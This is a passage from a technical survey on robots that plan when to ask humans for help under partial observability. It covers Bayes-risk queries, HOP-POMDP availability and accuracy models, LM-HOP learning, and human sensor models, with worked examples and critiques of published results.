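Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, changed what the robot asks the expert. The robot says which action it thinks is best and asks whether to take it. If the expert says no, it proposes the next best, until the expert agrees. Unlike MEDUSA, the robot has to learn the rewards as well as the probabilities, and it never sees a reward directly. The journal version, Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), published under the same title, improved the learning method and tested it on more problems.

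The robot again holds a pool of candidate models. To decide whether to ask, it calculates the Bayes risk of each domain action, which is the expected loss from taking that action instead of the best one:

BR(a) = Σₘ p(m) · [ Qₘ(bₘ, a) − Qₘ(bₘ, aₘ) ]

Here p(m) is the probability of model m, bₘ is the robot's belief under that model, and aₘ is the best action under it. The value Qₘ comes from solving m as a full POMDP. The risk BR(a) is never positive. If ξ is the cost of asking, the robot asks when even the least risky action has BR(a) < −ξ.

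Suppose the robot in the two-office example has taken B and has two candidate models. Model 1, with probability 0.8, correctly puts it at office 2 with probability 0.75. Model 2, with probability 0.2, reverses the two offices. Turning C is worth 5 under model 1 and −5 under model 2, while turning B is worth the opposite. The risks are:

- BR(C) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5 − 5) = −2
- BR(B) = 0.8 × (−5 − 5) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

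If ξ = 1, the robot asks, because even C has an expected loss of 2.

The expert knows the true model and the robot's history, so the expert answers C. The robot learns which turn is better given what it has seen, but not which office it is in. It turns C and is still wrong a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 5 before the penalty for asking. If it had asked which office it was in, it would have earned 10.

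The Bayes-risk rule resembles QMDP, but it assumes that the robot will know the correct model, rather than its state, from the next step on. The robot will therefore look at a sign to find out where it is, but it will never choose a domain action in order to learn how its world works, so it depends on questions for that.

### Updating the candidates

After a series of actions and answers, the probability of each model is

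p(m | h, Ψ) ∝ p(Ψ | m) · p(h | m) · p(m)

where h is the history of domain actions and observations and Ψ is the set of expert answers. The journal version draws new candidates in two stages. It first guesses a sequence of states that fits the history, counts the transitions and observations in that sequence, and draws new probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distributions. It repeats this several times, and draws the rewards separately. It then solves each candidate and checks whether it would have chosen the expert's action each time the robot asked.

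Doshi-Velez and colleagues allowed for an error probability pₑ, which they set to 0.3, because ruling out every candidate that disagreed with the expert even once might eliminate the whole pool after a few answers. Each agreement multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.7 and each disagreement by 0.3. In the example, the answer C raises the probability of model 1 from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. The risk of turning C shrinks to −0.97, so the robot would not ask again in the same situation.

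If the risk estimates are accurate, the robot loses at most ξ per action compared with acting optimally. Over a long task this can add up to ξ/(1 − γ), which is 20 for ξ = 1 and γ = 0.95. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also proved that the robot asks only finitely many questions. The proof relies on each answer eliminating at least one model, but an answer with pₑ = 0.3 only lowers a model's weight.

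### Test problems and results

The 2008 experiments compared three agents on standard simulated problems. One never learned, a passive agent learned only from its own history, and an active agent could also ask the expert. The table gives the average shortfall from the optimal reward, so lower numbers are better.

| Problem | States | Active | Passive | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
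| Shuttle | 8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
| Hallway | 57 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The active agent did best on every problem, but partly because it took the expert's recommended action whenever it asked. On Hallway, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 repetitions, and Doshi and colleagues got the result in the table only by telling the agent which states could follow which.

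The 2012 experiments give better evidence of learning. Doshi-Velez and colleagues ran six problems with 2 to 26 states for 5,000 interactions each. The active agent performed fairly steadily from the start while generally asking fewer questions over time, so it was making more good decisions by itself. By the end it was 60 points ahead of the passive agent on Tiger and 125 ahead on Gridworld, but the passive agent had nearly caught up on Shuttle. Performance occasionally dipped on problems that required an exact sequence of moves.

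### Why ask for actions instead of numbers?

Most reinforcement learning methods need a numerical reward after each action. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that people are bad at supplying one, citing earlier research that found such feedback often inaccurate. A person may know that the robot should turn left without knowing whether a wrong turn should score −10 or −100. Asking for the state can be just as difficult, because planners often use abstract states that mean little to a user. Asking about actions also lets the robot learn that a move is dangerous without trying it.

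This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared people's answers to the different kinds of question. Recommended actions also leave much about the rewards undetermined. In the two-office example, "turn C" is the right answer whether the rewards are ±10 or ±1. But the Bayes risk of turning C before asking is −2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, so with ξ = 1 the robot should ask only in the first case. The robot cannot learn the scale of the rewards from the expert's answers, so the designer has to specify the possible values.

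### The wheelchair experiments

Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, applied the idea to the speech interface of SmartWheeler, a robotic wheelchair that had to decide whether to carry out a spoken command or ask the user to clarify it. They noted that a human operator was always present during training and could take over from the robot more easily than describe its state. They cited evidence from psychology that people's stated preferences are inconsistent, so they preferred to infer the rewards from the actions people choose.

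Atrash and Pineau's method assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are known and learns the rewards. Whenever a candidate model's action matches the one the expert recommends, the robot shifts its reward estimates towards that candidate's. Seven people gave the wheelchair commands for 20 to 25 tasks each, which produced 263 recorded phrases, but a hand-built POMDP served as the expert in the learning experiments instead of a person. The learned models' actions matched the expert's more often over time, but still on fewer than about 160 of every 1,000 steps. Atrash and Pineau attributed this to the small amount of data.

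In a 2010 workshop paper, Atrash and Pineau, in *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters*, held the rewards and transitions fixed and learned how a user's intentions relate to what the speech recogniser reports. For each candidate m that agrees with the expert, the robot updates its counts for every state s and observation o:

α(s, o) ← α(s, o) + ℓ · f(o) · Pₘ(o | s)

Here ℓ is the learning rate, and f(o) is 1 minus the share of past observations that were o. The factor f gives rare events more weight. Without it, the wheelchair might learn to ask for clarification endlessly, because the expert recommends it most often.

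They tested a simplified interface with six movement commands and one request for clarification, and again used a hand-built POMDP as the expert, consulted at every step. The method imitated the expert better than support vector machines, a standard classification technique, which chose an action from the last two or four exchanges. A fixed window suits this task badly because "turn left" is easily confused with "turn right" and may take two exchanges to settle, while "stop" needs only one. However, different observation probabilities can produce the same policy, so matching the expert's actions does not guarantee that the robot has learned how its user speaks.

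### How much the expert has to know

The methods that ask about actions assume an expert who knows the best policy and always replies. Doshi and colleagues called it a "strong assumption" that the expert always replies, but considered it reasonable where people and machines work closely together, as in dialogue systems. They simulated the expert with a program that had solved the true model more thoroughly than the robot could solve its candidate models.

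A real person's advice may mislead the agent if the person knows more than the agent does. In the tiger problem, the correct advice for an uncertain agent is to listen, but somebody who can see the tiger would say which door to open. The agent would get its reward, and it would also count the advice as evidence for models in which opening a door under uncertainty is safe. Doshi and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. Their robot lists actions in order of preference to give the expert a sense of its uncertainty, so that the expert can recommend gathering information. This works only if the expert answers from the robot's point of view.

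The error probability pₑ applies to each answer independently, but someone who misunderstands the task may give the same bad advice every time. With pₑ = 0.3, three identical mistakes multiply the odds in favour of a wrong model by (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13.

Jaulmes and colleagues tested MEDUSA with an unreliable oracle on Hallway. When 10 per cent of the answers named a random wrong state, the robot still learned a good model, though it needed more questions. At 20 per cent it performed much worse, although it may not have finished learning. Each graph shows a single run, and Jaulmes reported that results varied widely between runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag took another approach in *Interactive Robot Education*, where the expert only states preferences among behaviours the robot demonstrates. Their model allows for answers that are wrong because the expert made a mistake or lost interest.

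### The cost of solving so many models

Rosenthal and colleagues objected that the earlier methods depended on an oracle and required too much computation. By their count, those methods had to solve 20 candidate POMDPs between 10³ and 10⁶ times to learn a problem as small as Tiger. Their algorithm, LM-HOP, learns without an oracle and recalculated its policy only 20 to 40 times on a problem of similar size.

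The lower figure is about right. On Tiger, Jaulmes drew and solved a new model at every step, so MEDUSA had solved about 2,000 models by the time it had asked 2,000 questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues replaced 50 candidates every 100 interactions, or about 2,500 over a full run. Both totals are far below a million. The comparison is also uneven, because LM-HOP took the transition probabilities as given and learned only how often two people answered and how accurate they were.

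The objection is stronger for larger problems. Jaulmes reported that sampling and solving one model of Tiger-Grid could take 60 minutes, and recommended doing so at least every 20 steps. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that learning rewards from expert answers started to become intractable on problems with more than 26 states. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDP-Based Dialogue Systems*, Png and Pineau (2011) still described scaling up these algorithms as a major challenge.

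## People who may be absent or wrong: the HOP-POMDP

Rosenthal and colleagues introduced the human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP, to plan for office workers who may be out or mistaken. The robot still asks "Where am I?", as it would ask an oracle, but the model assigns different probabilities to the replies. It also lets the robot use its own sensors.

### Location, availability, accuracy and cost

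Each person in the model has a known, fixed location, such as an office, and can help the robot only there. In state s the robot can ask only the person in s, so the model needs just one query action. If the robot is unsure where it is, it is also unsure whom it is asking, which makes it harder to learn who replies.

The person in s has an availability αₛ, the probability of replying at all, and an accuracy ηₛ, the probability that a reply is correct. If nobody replies before the robot gives up waiting, it receives a null answer. The observation probabilities for a question are:

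- O(s, ask, null) = 1 − αₛ
- O(s, ask, s) = αₛ · ηₛ
- the entries for all the wrong places add up to αₛ · (1 − ηₛ)

If both numbers are 1 everywhere, every person is an oracle. A place with nobody in it has αₛ = 0.

The equations give the total probability of a wrong answer but not how to divide it among the wrong places. Suppose there are 60 places, accuracy is 0.8, and the robot is unsure which of two neighbouring doors it has reached. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other 59 places, a reply that names one of the two doors favours it over its neighbour by 236 to 1. If people who make mistakes always name the neighbouring door instead, the ratio is only 4 to 1. The second case seems closer to how people get room numbers wrong, so a planner that spreads mistakes evenly will give replies far too much weight.

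The cost of asking, λₛ, can differ from person to person, and the robot knows it before planning. The cost applies only if the person replies, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a request without a reply bothered nobody. They point out that the robot can therefore try people who are less likely to be available.

The assumption makes sense for an empty office, but a null answer can also come from somebody who heard the robot and ignored it. The planner in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) distinguishes these cases by applying a penalty for asking whenever the person is in, whether or not that person agrees to help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies software agents that share one human supervisor. It applies one penalty when an agent notifies the person and a second if the person answers, so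 an unanswered question still counts as an interruption.

### One question in the two-office example

Suppose the person in office 2 replies with probability 0.7 and the person in office 3 with probability 0.4, as in one of Rosenthal and colleagues' simulations. For now, every reply is correct, there is no discounting, and the robot can ask only once. As before, a reply has a reward of −1 and the final turn has a reward of +10 or −10.

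If the robot has taken B, it is in office 2 with probability 0.75. The chance of a reply is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625, and a reply leads to a reward of 9. The person in office 3 is out more often, so silence lowers the probability that the robot is in office 2 from 0.75 to 0.6. Turning C then has an expected reward of 2, so asking has an expected reward of 0.625 × 9 + 0.375 × 2 = 6.375.

The same calculation for action C gives a higher figure:

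| Action taken | Chance of a reply | Likelier office after silence | Value of turning after silence | Expected reward with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.625 | Office 2 (0.60) | 2 | 6.375 |
| C | 0.475 | Office 3 (0.86) | 7.14 | 8.025 |

Without a question, both actions lead to an expected reward of 5. With one question, the robot should take C, even though this probably brings it to the person who is less often available, because an answer helps only if it changes what the robot does. After C, the robot's default is to turn as if it were in office 3, which is a mistake only in office 2, where the person replies 70 per cent of the time. After B, the default is a mistake only in office 3, where the person replies 40 per cent of the time. In the likelier office, a reply only confirms the default and lowers the reward by 1.

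As long as silence doesn't change the default, the gain from one question is

20 · P(default is wrong and the person replies) − P(any reply)

This is 3.5 − 0.475 = 3.025 after C and 2 − 0.625 = 1.375 after B. If unanswered requests carried the same penalty, the gains would fall to 2.5 and 1. A designer who sent the robot towards the most available people would choose the wrong route in this example.

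### How accurate a helper has to be

Now suppose that the helper always replies but is sometimes wrong, and that a wrong answer names the other office. A robot that follows the answer turns correctly with probability η, so its expected reward is 20η − 10, or 20η − 11 after the penalty of 1 for asking. Turning at once has an expected reward of 5, so asking is better only if η exceeds 0.8. If η is below 0.75, the robot should ignore the answer even if there is no penalty for asking, because its own belief is more reliable.

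The benefit of asking shrinks quickly when people may be both absent and wrong. With availabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.9 for both people, one question gives an expected reward of 7.075 after C but only 5.125 after B, where the robot gains almost nothing by asking.

### Asking the same person again

These figures assume the robot asks only once, but in a POMDP it can ask any number of times. A standard solver treats each reply as an independent draw from O, so if the person in office 2 doesn't answer, the solver still gives the next request a 0.7 chance of success. Since there is no penalty for an unanswered request, the best policy without discounting is to ask until somebody answers and then make the correct turn, for an expected reward of 9. In a real building, the person may have gone home, and the robot would keep asking at an empty office.

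Physical sensors can have the same problem. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) gives the example of a stationary robot pointing a camera at an unchanging scene. The detector's outputs on successive images are strongly correlated, and after a handful of images the robot learns nothing new. The outputs would be independent only if the robot knew everything about its surroundings that affects them. When the robot asks a person for help, the fact it lacks might be whether that person is in the office.

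Rosenthal and colleagues recognized that asking a person several times will not produce different observations, although planners commonly use repetition to overcome sensor noise. When nobody replies, their robot falls back on the QMDP action. This rule applies only while the robot is running. In the two-office example, the robot asks once and then turns.

This prevents the endless asking but leaves the plan unchanged. Without discounting, the solver assigns a value of 9 to both B and C, although they are worth 6.375 and 8.025. Discounting can make it choose the wrong one. With γ = 0.95, the solver's value on arrival is 8.23 after B and 8.20 after C, because the more available person is likely to answer sooner. If a person who misses the first request will miss all of them, the true values are 6.03 and 7.60, so the solver loses about 1.6 in reward by choosing B.

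Repeated silence also distorts the robot's belief if it counts each silence as new evidence. After B and one silence, the probability of office 2 is 0.6. If the robot asks again and gets no reply, the probability falls to 0.43, so it turns as if it were in office 3. But if the person was out all along, the second silence added no information, and office 2 is still the better guess. A robot that asks up to twice in this way and then turns earns 4.875 on average, less than the 5 it would have earned without asking.

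A more consistent solution is to add a hidden variable to the state for whether the person is in. It keeps the same value throughout the robot's visit, so the person either answers the first request or answers none. After B, the robot starts with these probabilities:

| | Person is in | Person is out |
|---|---|---|
| Office 2 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| Office 3 | 0.100 | 0.150 |

One silence rules out the first column and leaves 0.6 for office 2 and 0.4 for office 3. A second request would certainly fail, so making one would gain nothing. The solver also computes the correct values, 6.375 and 8.025, before the robot sets off, and chooses C. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) describes a "cop" robot that asks a person where a "robber" is hiding. The robot's planner assumes that every question will get an answer. The paper proposes a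 similar extension, which would add a null observation, include a model of the person's attention in the state, and let the robot skip a question when the person probably can't answer.

The disadvantage is a larger state space. For 37 offices, a separate in-or-out variable for each person gives 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) combinations. A planner can avoid most of this growth by recording only which people the robot has already tried. Rosenthal and Veloso did something similar for a robot that needed people to press lift buttons. Their algorithm removes each office from its list once the robot has chosen it, so the robot doesn't return there during the same search.

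Removing an office for good is too strict if its occupant has only gone for coffee. The hidden variable can allow for this by changing over time. Suppose the robot has taken B and received one silence, γ is 0.95, and an absent person returns with probability r at each step. Turning C at once is worth 2. Repeating the question until somebody answers is worth

8.5r / (0.05 + 0.95r)

which is more than 2 if r is above about 1.5 per cent. If every request cost 1, answered or not, repeating the question at every step would be better than turning only if r were above about 14 per cent. The assumption that unanswered requests are free therefore has a large effect on how long the robot pesters an empty office.

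In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can submit each question only once, and the question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the information elsewhere. The model treats the person's availability as independent from one period to the next, which is more reasonable for somebody who checks messages now and then than for somebody who may have left the building.

People can also repeat their mistakes, and the QMDP rule doesn't cover this because it applies only when there is no reply. Suppose the helper always replies, with an accuracy of 0.8, the level at which asking one question after B leaves the expected reward unchanged. A solver that treats the answers as independent would have the robot ask again whenever a reply contradicts its belief, and would calculate an expected reward of 6.56. If the person gives the same answer each time, the robot asks 1.7 questions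 on average and then follows the first answer. It earns 4.3, less than if it had not asked.

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) applied the idea of a persistent hidden variable to the quality of advice. Their agent receives suggested actions from an adviser whose reliability it doesn't know. The adviser can be one of five types, from one who suggests actions at random to one who nearly always suggests the best action. The type is part of the hidden state, so each suggestion changes the agent's belief about the adviser as well as about the world. In some versions the type can change with a small probability at each step, for instance because a human operator gets tired. Each request carries a penalty, and the designer can also limit the number of requests.

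They tested this with simulated advisers in Tag, a pursuit game. When the advice was random, an agent that wrongly assumed a good adviser asked 21.6 times per trial and earned a reward of −15.0. An agent that learned the adviser's type asked 0.33 times and earned −11.3, close to the −10.8 of an agent that never asked. With a good adviser, the learning agent earned −7.36, almost the same as an agent that knew the adviser's quality from the start. Allowing for changes in type helped the agent recover when the adviser got worse, but led to more requests and a lower reward when the advice was always random.

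This solves only part of the repetition problem. Even when the agent knows the adviser's type, the model treats every suggestion as an independent draw, so an adviser who is generally reliable but wrong about one corridor will seem more convincing each time the agent asks about it.

### LM-HOP: learning who answers

The HOP-POMDP needs an availability and an accuracy for every person, and a designer will rarely know these before the robot starts work. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates them while the robot carries out its tasks. It keeps a single model and repeats four steps:

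1. Take either a random action or the action that the current policy recommends.
2. Update the belief.
3. If the action was a question, adjust the estimates for every person the robot might have been asking.
4. If the replies differ significantly from what the current model predicts, put the new estimates into the model and solve it again.

The robot can't assign a reply to one person with certainty, so the third step divides it according to the belief. In run t of the task, the availability estimate for each state s changes as follows:

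- after a reply, α̂ₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · α̂ₛ + b(s)/t
- after silence, α̂ₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · α̂ₛ

Suppose both estimates are 0.5 in the tenth run, and the robot takes B, asks and hears nothing. The estimate for office 2 falls to 0.4625 and the one for office 3 to 0.4875. Later runs have less effect because of the division by t.

The accuracy estimates change in a similar way. A reply of "office 2" raises the estimate for the person in office 2 and lowers the estimates for everybody else, each in proportion to the robot's belief that it is at that person's office. The robot has no oracle to check replies against, so it judges them by what it already believes. If it believes it is in office 2 but is really in office 3, the correct reply "office 3" lowers the estimate for the person in office 2, even though the robot never asked that person.

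Silence causes a similar error. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that the estimates may not converge to the true values, because an always-available person will get some of the blame for someone else's absence. Suppose the person in office 2 always replies, the person in office 3 never does, and the robot starts with equal estimates and always takes B. Every silence comes from office 3, but the robot at first attributes three quarters of each one to office 2. In the simulation with true availabilities of 70 and 40 per cent, the estimates after 5,000 runs were 67 and 41 per cent. Both errors are small and in the direction misplaced blame would produce.

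### Deciding when to replan

Solving a POMDP is slow, so LM-HOP does it only when a chi-squared test shows that the model no longer fits. For each person, the test compares the numbers of replies and silences with the numbers that the model predicts:

χ² = (replies − nα)² / (nα) + (silences − n(1 − α))² / (n(1 − α))

Here n is the number of questions attributed to that person and α is the availability in the current model. The robot replans if χ² is above 3.84, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. With α = 0.7 and 50 questions, the model predicts 35 replies, and the robot keeps its policy only if it has received between 29 and 41. After 200 questions, a difference of 13 replies from the predicted 140 triggers replanning, so the test detects smaller errors as data accumulate. Raising the threshold to 6.64, for 99 per cent confidence, makes the robot replan less often. The formula needs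 an exception when α is 0, the starting value in the experiments, because it would divide by zero.

In the simulations, learning people's accuracy as well as their availability took about ten more recalculations than learning availability alone, for a total of 30 to 40. The estimates converged within 1,000 to 2,000 runs.

### How much to explore

A robot that starts with α = 0 for everybody has no reason to ask, so it doesn't find out that people would have answered. LM-HOP takes random actions to prevent this. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues later objected that Rosenthal's planning framework treats availability as known, so the robot can't plan to ask people in order to learn how helpful they are.

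The exploration rule in the published algorithm appears to contain an error. Before each action in run t, the robot draws a random number ρ and takes a random action if ρ > 1/t. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the robot never explores in the first run, but explores half the time in the second and 99.9 per cent of the time in the thousandth. Learning algorithms usually explore less as their estimates improve. Reversing the inequality would make exploration decline over time, but the robot would then take only about ten random actions at any given step of the task in 10,000 runs.

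Rosenthal and colleagues compared LM-HOP with a robot that always acted at random and one that always followed its current policy. They averaged the reward over 10,000 runs:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Explore only | −0.215 |
| LM-HOP | 3.021 |
| Exploit only | 4.742 |
| Optimal policy, with the true values known | 5.577 |

These numbers contradict the paper's introduction, which says that LM-HOP earns more reward than either alternative, and its conclusion, which describes LM-HOP's reward as "consistently higher". The exploit-only robot earned over 50 per cent more than LM-HOP. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP because the exploit-only robot's reward depended on which path it happened to choose first, and was very low if it began with the path where people were less available. A designer might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid such failures, but the paper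 doesn't say how often they occurred or how much the rewards varied.

The low average is also hard to reconcile with the speed of learning. If LM-HOP had earned nothing for the first 2,000 runs and then followed the optimal policy, it would have averaged 4.46. It must have kept choosing poor actions long after its estimates had settled, probably because it was still exploring. But if it had used the printed rule, it would have acted almost entirely at random and scored about the same as the explore-only robot. The program probably used some other schedule, and with a better one LM-HOP might have beaten the exploit-only robot.

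The explore-only robot learned faster at first because LM-HOP's initial policy didn't include questions. LM-HOP converged faster later, once its policy included them. Learning accuracy as well as availability made no statistically significant difference to the average reward. In one example, both people had a true accuracy of 0.5. If their wrong answers always named the other office, their replies were no better than chance, so the most useful thing the robot could learn was to stop asking.

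Even a planner that takes its uncertainty about the helper into account may never ask for help, and so never learn how good the helper is. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested agents that learn their adviser's type in RockSample, a simulated task in which an agent collects valuable rocks. When each request carried a penalty of 1, these agents never asked, however good the adviser was. With the best adviser, an agent that assumed good advice from the start scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for one without advice. The type-learning agents missed this gain because, under their initial belief, the expected benefit of a first request was too small to justify the penalty.

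### A longer route with more people

Rosenthal and colleagues also applied the HOP-POMDP to a map of their own building, using availability figures from a study of 78 offices. The robot had to travel from a hallway to a laboratory in the northern part of the building. They represented this area as a graph of 60 nodes, 37 of them offices. Each move took the robot to the next node with probability 0.9 and left it where it was with probability 0.1. The robot received a reward of 100 for reaching the laboratory and lost 1 for each answered question.

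Small errors in movement soon make the robot unsure of its position. After ten attempted moves along a corridor, it has advanced all ten nodes with probability 0.35, nine with probability 0.39 and eight with probability 0.19. It could easily turn one door too early or too late, but somebody nearby could tell it where it is.

The HOP-POMDP policy took a longer route than the shortest path, past offices whose occupants were more often available. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that this makes the robot more likely to find somebody to ask, and so makes more trips succeed. The first claim follows from the availability figures, but they gave no success rates for the two routes, so the test doesn't show how many more trips would succeed or whether the improvement would justify the extra distance.

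The advantage of such a detour could be large. If a short route passes three people who are each available 20 per cent of the time, the robot has a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one. On a longer route with five people who are each available 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 99 per cent. But a planner that treats repeated requests as independent will underestimate this difference. It would calculate that the robot could stop at the first office on the short route, ask ten times, and have an 89 per cent chance of a reply.

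## Questions about part of the world: human sensor models and targeted queries

In both the OPOMDP and the HOP-POMDP, the robot can ask only one kind of question, and a correct answer tells it the whole state. This is reasonable when the state is just the robot's location. But a robot that stacks boxes also has to know where each box is and where its weight lies. Hoelscher, Koert and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Human Feedback in POMDP Execution and Specification*, objected that describing such a state in full can be cumbersome or even infeasible for a person. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, wanted a drone to find a moving target with a person's help. They objected that a question about the robot's own location leaves out most of what that person might know, such as whether the target is north of a farm.

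Both groups let the robot ask targeted queries, which are questions about one property of the world. An answer makes some states more likely than others without singling one out. A robot would need at least six yes-or-no answers on average to find the right place among 64 equally likely ones, but it can often choose its next action with much less information.

The robot can use a partial answer only if it knows how likely a person is to give that answer in each possible state. Researchers call this probability distribution a human sensor model. The availability and accuracy figures in a HOP-POMDP are a simple human sensor model in which every reply is either right or wrong. A phrase such as "near the lift" has no sharp boundary, so it needs a model in which the probability changes gradually with position.

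### How "near the lift" becomes a probability

Human sensor models come from data fusion, the field that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. In *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion*, Kaupp (2008) treated human operators as additional sensors, using a human sensor model to convert their reports into the same kind of probabilities that the robot used for its own readings. The robot asked an operator only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeded the cost of getting it. In a user study, this system did better than ordinary remote control on performance, workload and usability. Burks and colleagues trace their account of when a question is worthwhile to *Human-robot communication for collaborative decision making* (Kaupp, Makarenko and Durrant-Whyte, 2010).

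Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, showed that a softmax function can generally model reports of this kind. If a person chooses one of several phrases to describe a position x, the probability of phrase j is

P(j | x) = exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · x + bₖ)

The weights w and biases b determine where one phrase becomes more likely than another and how sharply the probabilities change there. A designer can learn them by asking people to describe known positions. At every position, the probabilities of all the phrases sum to 1.

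Suppose people in the two-office building choose between "before the lift", "near the lift" and "past the lift". If x is the distance past the lift in metres, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, and the biases are 0, 4 and 0, the probability of "near the lift" is 0.97 at the lift itself, 0.88 at one metre, 0.50 at two and 0.12 at three. Office 2 is three metres before the lift and office 3 is one metre past it. The robot has taken B, so its belief is 0.75 for office 2 and 0.25 for office 3. A passer-by then tells it that it is near the lift:

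- office 2: 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09
- office 3: 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22

Dividing by the total, 0.31, gives probabilities of 0.29 for office 2 and 0.71 for office 3. The robot should now turn as if it were in office 3, although the passer-by never named an office.

The robot can also calculate in advance whether to ask "Am I near the lift?" If it takes "yes" to mean office 3 and "no" to mean office 2, it will turn correctly with probability 0.88. Its expected reward is then 7.6, or 6.6 after the penalty of 1 for asking. The expected reward is 5 for turning at once and 9 for asking someone who always names the right office. "Which office is this?" is the better question only if people name the right office more than 88 per cent of the time, which visitors might not. Asking about a window equally far from both offices would not help the robot choose.

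The arithmetic is harder when the position can be any point on a map, because a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief multiplied by a softmax has no exact formula. *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling* (Ahmed, Sample and colleagues, 2011) gives a one-dimensional example. The robot's belief about an object's position has a mean of −1.5 metres and a variance of 4, and a person reports that the object is "near west" of the origin. A careful numerical calculation moves the mean to −3.4 and reduces the variance to 1.1. A faster approximation gets the mean nearly right but gives a variance of only 0.21, which would make the robot far too confident.

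Their method uses the fast approximation to decide where to draw samples, then calculates the mean and variance from them. This gave a variance of 1.06. The method helps most when a report contradicts the robot's belief. In a second example, the robot believed that the object was around −9 metres and the person reported "near east". The correct new mean was 2.1. Their method gave 2.2, while sampling from the old belief gave −0.3 because few samples fell in the right area.

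Ahmed and colleagues also tried the method with a real robot and a person, who searched together for five traffic cones behind walls in a 5 by 10.5 metre area. The person could see only a small part of the area directly but could also view the robot's camera images. The team found all five cones within 15 minutes in two missions and took 21 minutes in a third. Without the person's reports, the robot's best result was two cones in 15 minutes and three in 20. The difference is large, though three missions are too few to estimate it precisely.

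The person sent an average of 61 messages per mission, many of them repetitions. A message such as "something is behind wall 2" didn't identify a particular cone, so the robot gave it less weight, and the person had to repeat it until the robot's belief changed. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021) deals with the related problem of statements that may refer to the wrong object.

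Repeating a message shifts the belief further because the update treats each message as new evidence, as a HOP-POMDP planner does with repeated answers. In the lift example, a second "near the lift" from the same passer-by would raise the probability of office 3 from 0.71 to 0.95, even if the passer-by had not looked again.

### Learning what people mean from maps

A softmax fitted to one landmark may not suit another, because whether people call a place "near" or "in front of" a building depends on the building's size and shape. Earlier methods used rules written by experts to adjust the probabilities. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict these probabilities from an image of the map. They showed 56 crowdworkers locations on maps of Bangkok and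 Washington, DC, and asked whether phrases such as "next to" described each one. They did not take a majority vote of the answers, because they wanted the network to learn how much people disagree.

The network learned that a building with several entrances has several places "in front of" it. It also learned that people ignore recesses in a small building's outline when they judge what is near it, which the experts' rules did not account for. On new maps, it predicted people's answers about as well as the rules did, with a mean error score of 0.384 against 0.387, and it made fewer very bad predictions. Its main advantage is therefore that nobody has to write a rule for each phrase.

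Sitdhipol and colleagues then simulated 150 searches for a suspicious bag. A person watched security cameras and typed sentences such as "The bag is not in front of Building 8". A language model extracted the phrase and the landmark, and the robot headed for the likeliest position. The robot took 1,054 steps on average when it combined these sentences with its own sensor, 1,804 with the sentences alone and 2,021 with the sensor alone. The robot never asked the person anything, so the experiment shows the benefit of volunteered information but doesn't test whether a robot can choose good questions.

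### Asking about one box at a time

In the test problem of Hoelscher and colleagues, a robot arm builds a tower from paper boxes. A coin hidden in each box shifts the box's centre of mass, so the box may fall if the robot puts it in the wrong place. The robot can find the coin's position by placing the box on the tower and seeing whether it stays. It can also ask a person, who can open the boxes. Each query names one object and one property, here the coin's position in a particular box.

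With five boxes, the problem has 933,120 states. If each coin could be in any of six positions, a complete answer about the coins alone would have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible values. An answer about one box would have six possible values, and a person could give it by opening that box.

The planner represents the robot's policy as a graph with a fixed number of nodes. Each node specifies an action and, for each possible observation, the next node. The planner simulates the current policy forward on a sample of states, then works backward through the graph, improving the action and links at each node. Because it samples states instead of listing them all, it can handle large problems. Planning for five boxes without questions took about 40 seconds on average, and allowing targeted queries did not make planning much slower. But this task has only one useful question per box, so the result is weak evidence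 about problems with hundreds of possible questions.

Hoelscher and colleagues compared targeted queries with a full-state oracle in a box-stacking task, where a trial failed if a box fell from above a set height. Both kinds of question greatly improved the success rate, especially when even a short fall ended the trial, because the robot then had to know the weights before it started stacking. The oracle required information about all five boxes every time. With targeted queries, when short falls did no harm, the robot asked less and learned more by placing boxes itself, which took slightly more moves.

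This is a sensible division of work, but it depends on how the model penalizes questions. The robot's only reward was for finishing the tower, so asking a question took time but carried no separate penalty. If the model also penalized questions for taking up the person's time, the robot would presumably test more boxes itself.

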